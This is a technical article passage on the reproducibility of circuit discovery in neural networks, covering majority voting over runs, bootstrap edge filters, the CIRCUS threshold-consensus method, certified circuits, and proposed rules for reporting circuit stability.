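A strict intersection keeps only the edges that appear in every run. Here that leaves two edges that don't connect, because run 5's circuit links A to B through D. Nothing can then pass from the input to the output. A majority vote keeps the edges that appear in at least three runs, which recovers both routes and drops the edges that appear in only one run.

The gap between taking the intersection and taking a majority vote widens with more runs. If each run has a 90% chance of finding an edge, that edge has only a 12% chance of appearing in all of 20 runs, but it is almost certain to appear in a majority of them.

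Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three extractions and keeping the edges found in two or more. When they ran three extractions on inputs of the same kind, 27 to 79% of the edges appeared in only one or two of the circuits. An intersection would discard all of these edges, while a majority vote would keep those found twice.

Majority voting can produce an unstable or incomplete circuit. An edge that each run has a 50% chance of finding passes the vote only about half the time, however many runs there are. Interchangeable components can also split the vote: if five runs pick three interchangeable heads two, two and one times, no head gets a majority, and the consensus circuit lacks a step that every individual circuit had. Researchers have to measure the consensus circuit's faithfulness separately, because no search produced it. If the prompts engage more than one mechanism,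 researchers may also need to group the prompts before voting.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani applied the same kind of rule to individual prompts to build their consensus sets. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) counted how often edges recurred in the circuits that vision transformers use to recognise classes of object in images. Across repeated searches for the same class, 34.5% of edges appeared in at least 90% of runs.

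A vote records whether each run selected an edge but ignores how close the edge was to the cut-off. One entry to a 2025 competition in circuit discovery, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task: Improving Circuit Faithfulness via Better Edge Selection*, uses the scores themselves. It computes each edge's score on *T* bootstrap datasets and keeps the edge if the interval

$$\mu_e\pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{T}}$$

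lies entirely beyond a threshold on one side. Here $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ are the mean and standard deviation of the *T* scores. The aim is to keep edges whose effect has a consistent sign.

The interval is too narrow for this purpose. Each of the *T* scores is already an average over a whole dataset, so $\sigma_e$ measures the uncertainty of that average. Dividing it by $\sqrt{T}$ shrinks the interval with every extra resample, even though resampling adds no data. For an edge with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.02, the interval should run from about −0.03 to 0.05. With 100 resamples, the formula gives 0.006 to 0.014, which makes the sign look certain. The filter may still help to rank edges, but it does not provide 95% confidence.

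Another entry, *Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods* (2025), combines discovery methods instead of datasets. One version uses EAP-IG scores as the starting point for edge pruning. Combining several methods, including that one, gave the best results on the competition's performance measures, but these results do not show that the combined circuits are more repeatable.

### One graph under many thresholds

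*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) keeps the data fixed and varies the pruning threshold. The method starts with an attribution graph, which describes how a model produces one output token on one prompt. To build the graph, researchers replace the model's MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder, which is trained to approximate the blocks' outputs using a small number of active features. The graph's nodes include these features, the input tokens and the output, and its edges record the direct effects between them. The graph is usually too large to read, so researchers prune it to the nodes and edges that account for a chosen share of the influence on the output.

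CIRCUS prunes the same graph in *B* ways and gives each edge the stability score

$$s(e)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbb{1}\big[e\in E^{(b)}\big],$$

where $E^{(b)}$ is the set of edges that survive pruning *b*. The strict consensus circuit contains the edges with a score of 1. Parekh calls disputed edges with a large influence contingent and suggests reporting them as alternative routes.

According to the ICML 2026 abstract, the *CIRCUS* consensus circuit is 28 times smaller than the union of all the pruned graphs and retains 86% of the full graph's causal influence. A March 2026 version gives a reduction of about 40 times and includes the underlying figures for one prompt.

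| Node threshold | Edge threshold | Edges kept | Influence retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95% | 625 | 0.78 |
| 80% | 98% | 6,917 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 99% | 25,478 | 0.93 |

The consensus has 625 edges and the union has 25,478, the same sizes as the smallest and largest graphs. The three graphs are therefore nested, and the vote returns the same circuit as the strictest setting alone. The 40-fold reduction is just the ratio between the sizes of the largest and smallest graphs, so adding a more lenient setting would increase it without changing the circuit.

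Nesting also explains two of Parekh's other results. On all 20 prompts, the consensus retained at least as much influence as the weakest of the pruned graphs, which is guaranteed when the consensus is one of those graphs. Parekh also takes the low mean Jaccard index between the three graphs, 0.13, as a sign of disagreement, but nested graphs of these sizes have exactly that index.

A larger, more informative experiment used 25 combinations of thresholds. The consensus shrank to 180 edges and retained 0.72 of the influence, so some of the strictest setting's 625 edges were missing from graphs made with other combinations. Keeping the edges found in at least half of the graphs gave 1,588 edges and retained 0.82 of the influence. The consensus depends on which thresholds the analyst includes, but the analyst can at least report their range.

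Comparing circuits of equal size is fairer than comparing the consensus with the union. The 625-edge consensus retained 0.78 of the influence, a modest gain over the 0.73 retained by the 625 most influential edges of the union. A strict consensus can still leave out much of the influence. On the same prompt, 6,214 contingent edges carried 45% of the total influence of the edges present, nearly as much as the 47% carried by the consensus.

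To check the circuits against the original model, Parekh divided the residual stream into slots, one for each layer and token position. On each of 20 prompts, Parekh zeroed a random half of the slots and then restored the clean activations in the slots that the consensus circuit used. This raised the correct token's logit by 19.4 on average, compared with 1.6 when restoring a matched set of slots outside the circuit. Restoring the consensus slots raised the logit more than restoring the matched set on 17 of the 20 prompts (p = 0.0026).

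The result was weaker when Parekh filled the damaged slots with activations from another prompt instead of zeros. The consensus slots had the higher average gain, 7.3 against 0.4, but did better on only 13 prompts. Both tests restored whole slots of the residual stream, so they support the circuit's locations but provide little evidence about the edges between them.

The ICML abstract reports that the advantage held on 94% of prompts for Gemma and 95% for Llama, and on 50 reasoning tasks. It calls the share of influence retained a "certificate", because a lower share provably means a less faithful circuit. The March version treats this share only as a stand-in for faithfulness, suitable only for comparisons within the method. The share measures influence in the graph of the approximation, which may differ from influence in the model.

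All the pruned graphs also come from a single calculation on one prompt. An error in the transcoder or the edge weights can therefore appear in every graph and pass the vote. The March experiments used models of one to two billion parameters and short completions.

### Certified circuits

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) start with a concept dataset, such as 50 images of one kind of object, and delete each example independently with probability *q*. They then use an ordinary discovery method to find a circuit from the remaining examples. They repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component appears. These counts act as votes on whether the component belongs in the circuit, and they prove how much the dataset can change before a vote could be reversed.

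The method certifies a component as part of the circuit if more than a share τ of the runs include it, and as outside the circuit if more than τ of the runs exclude it. Otherwise it abstains, and the component is left out of the circuit. Because 1,000 runs only estimate the true share, Anani and colleagues test each component statistically and correct for the number of components tested, so that all the certified decisions hold simultaneously with 99.9% confidence.

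The reason this gives a guarantee is fairly simple. Suppose someone replaces *r* examples in the dataset. With probability $q^r$, the random deletion removes every affected example, and the search sees the same data as it would have without the change. The change can therefore shift a component's share of the vote by at most $1-q^r$. A component that starts above τ keeps its majority if $\tau-(1-q^r)\ge 1/2$, so the largest change covered is

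$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log q}\right\rfloor.$$

For images, Anani and colleagues used $q=0.6$ and $\tau=0.95$. Replacing one image can lower a share of 0.95 to 0.55 at worst, which is still a majority, but replacing two could lower it to 0.31. The certificate therefore covers one edit, which can remove a whole image, add any image, or replace one image with any other.

The guarantee does not cover replacing two images or using a new set of photographs of the same object. Slightly brightening every image counts as 50 edits, and a bootstrap resample leaves out about 18 of the 50 images on average, so both are far outside the guarantee. The guarantee also holds only if the model, the discovery method and its settings stay the same.

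The theorem guarantees that a component keeps its majority, but not that its share stays above τ, so the certified circuit can still change. If an edit lowers a component's share from 0.96 to 0.56, most runs still include the component, but the whole procedure would now abstain on it.

The main tests used ResNet-101, an image classifier, and 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The components were 3,840 feature channels, each responding to some visual pattern. When Anani and colleagues repeated the certification 40 times, the circuits for a class had a mean overlap index of 0.973, and the index exceeded 0.95 even for the least stable classes. But these repetitions used the same images and changed only the random deletions. The high overlap therefore shows that 1,000 runs are enough to make the vote repeatable, but it doesn't show whether the circuit would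 stay the same with new data.

Anani and colleagues also searched for circuits again on four collections of unusual or altered images. The certified circuits generally overlapped more with their ImageNet versions than ordinary circuits did, though both varied widely on one collection. This is better evidence about the effect of changing the data, but they compared the circuits at the size where certification improved accuracy the most.

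On ImageNet, the certified circuits kept about a third of the channels and reached 95% accuracy, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full model. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, the certified circuits scored 94% and the full model 7%. Circuits that score so much higher than the model do not faithfully describe what the model does with those images. The test also ran each circuit only on images of its own class, so a goldfish circuit that labelled every image "goldfish" would score 100%.

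A plain majority vote over the same 1,000 runs also beat ordinary circuits, but by less than certification did. Anani and colleagues infer that components with divided votes tend to respond to misleading cues, such as the hand next to a watch. On a vision transformer, the peak accuracy of certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two percentage points, so the large gains may be specific to ResNets.

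The method also works with EAP-IG on language models. On IOI, Greater-Than and a harder version of IOI in GPT-2 small, certified and ordinary circuits both reached 100% accuracy on prompts of the original kind, but the certified ones used 38 to 75% fewer edges. The certificates covered up to 59 edits to a dataset of 100 prompts.

The largest certificates need a deletion probability of 0.99, which leaves one prompt on average and no prompts in about 37% of runs. An edge can then get 95% of the votes only if the search also returns it when the sample is empty. If the software redraws empty samples instead, the proof no longer applies as stated. The certificate for nine edits on IOI is easier to interpret because its deletion probability of 0.95 leaves five prompts on average and almost never leaves zero.

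### Rules for reporting stability

Méloux and colleagues propose that researchers in every circuit study repeat their search on at least 100 bootstrap datasets and report the mean Jaccard index and the coefficient of variation of circuit error. Researchers could still publish a circuit that falls below the tentative stability threshold of 0.8, with a warning about its structure.

They also ask researchers to justify their settings and, ideally, to test alternatives. If a circuit appears only under one combination of settings, researchers should report this. They should also vary the intervention rather than rely on one corruption or ablation, for example by increasing the noise on the input in steps, and report where the circuit begins to change.

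A hundred resamples can take little extra computation. EAP and EAP-IG score each prompt separately before averaging, so researchers can store the scores and resample them. Anani and colleagues did this with their image classifier, and 1,000 runs took 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.0 second for one. ACDC would need a full search each time, because whether it removes an edge depends on which edges it has already removed.

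A single threshold probably can't suit circuits of all sizes. If two circuits have *k* edges each, and each has *m* edges that the other lacks, their Jaccard index is $(k-m)/(k+m)$. The table shows how many edges can differ while the index stays above 0.8.

| Edges in each circuit | Edges that can differ |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 111 |

Two five-edge circuits fall below the threshold if they differ in even one edge, even if the two differing edges have nearly equal scores. Two 1,000-edge circuits can differ in 111 edges and still meet it, even if these include the only connection to the output. Random circuits would also meet it if they contained more than about 89% of the graph. The threshold is still demanding in practice, since the averages in Méloux and colleagues' own study all fell below it.

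Lowering the threshold for small circuits would not fix this, because the index gives vital and marginal edges equal weight. Researchers could instead report the index with the circuit's size and the chance level, and list how often each edge appeared. Readers could then see whether the disagreement is confined to a few weak edges. Méloux and colleagues go further and suggest reporting a probability distribution over circuits instead of a single diagram.

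Bayat Makou and colleagues add that researchers should check whether two circuits behave differently before concluding that the model uses different mechanisms. They also recommend reporting results separately for each model when a study covers several model sizes. Pooling results across models can create a correlation that no single model shows, because circuit size and accuracy both change with model size.

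### Reproducible but wrong

A circuit can pass stability checks and still have nothing to do with the task. A discovery method that ignores its data and always returns the first 100 edges on the list of the model's edges would produce such a circuit. Running it on a hundred bootstrap datasets would give a Jaccard index of exactly 1, a majority vote would be unanimous, and the deletion procedure would certify every edge. The certificate would be true, because changing an example would not change the circuit.

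Repeating a circuit search averages out random errors, but it cannot remove an error that every run makes. For example, a search that corrupts one component at a time can miss both of two redundant heads on every dataset. Five runs would then all return a circuit without those heads.

The fixed list of 100 edges would fail a faithfulness test on new prompts. A method that always returned the whole model would pass that test and be perfectly stable but explain nothing, so circuit size matters too. Researchers can also check that a method finds different circuits for different tasks or image classes. Li and Subramani's consensus sets failed this check in one Gemma model, where two tasks had the same set. Żukowska and colleagues found that the edges present in every run differed between image classes, as expected if the edges are related to the class.
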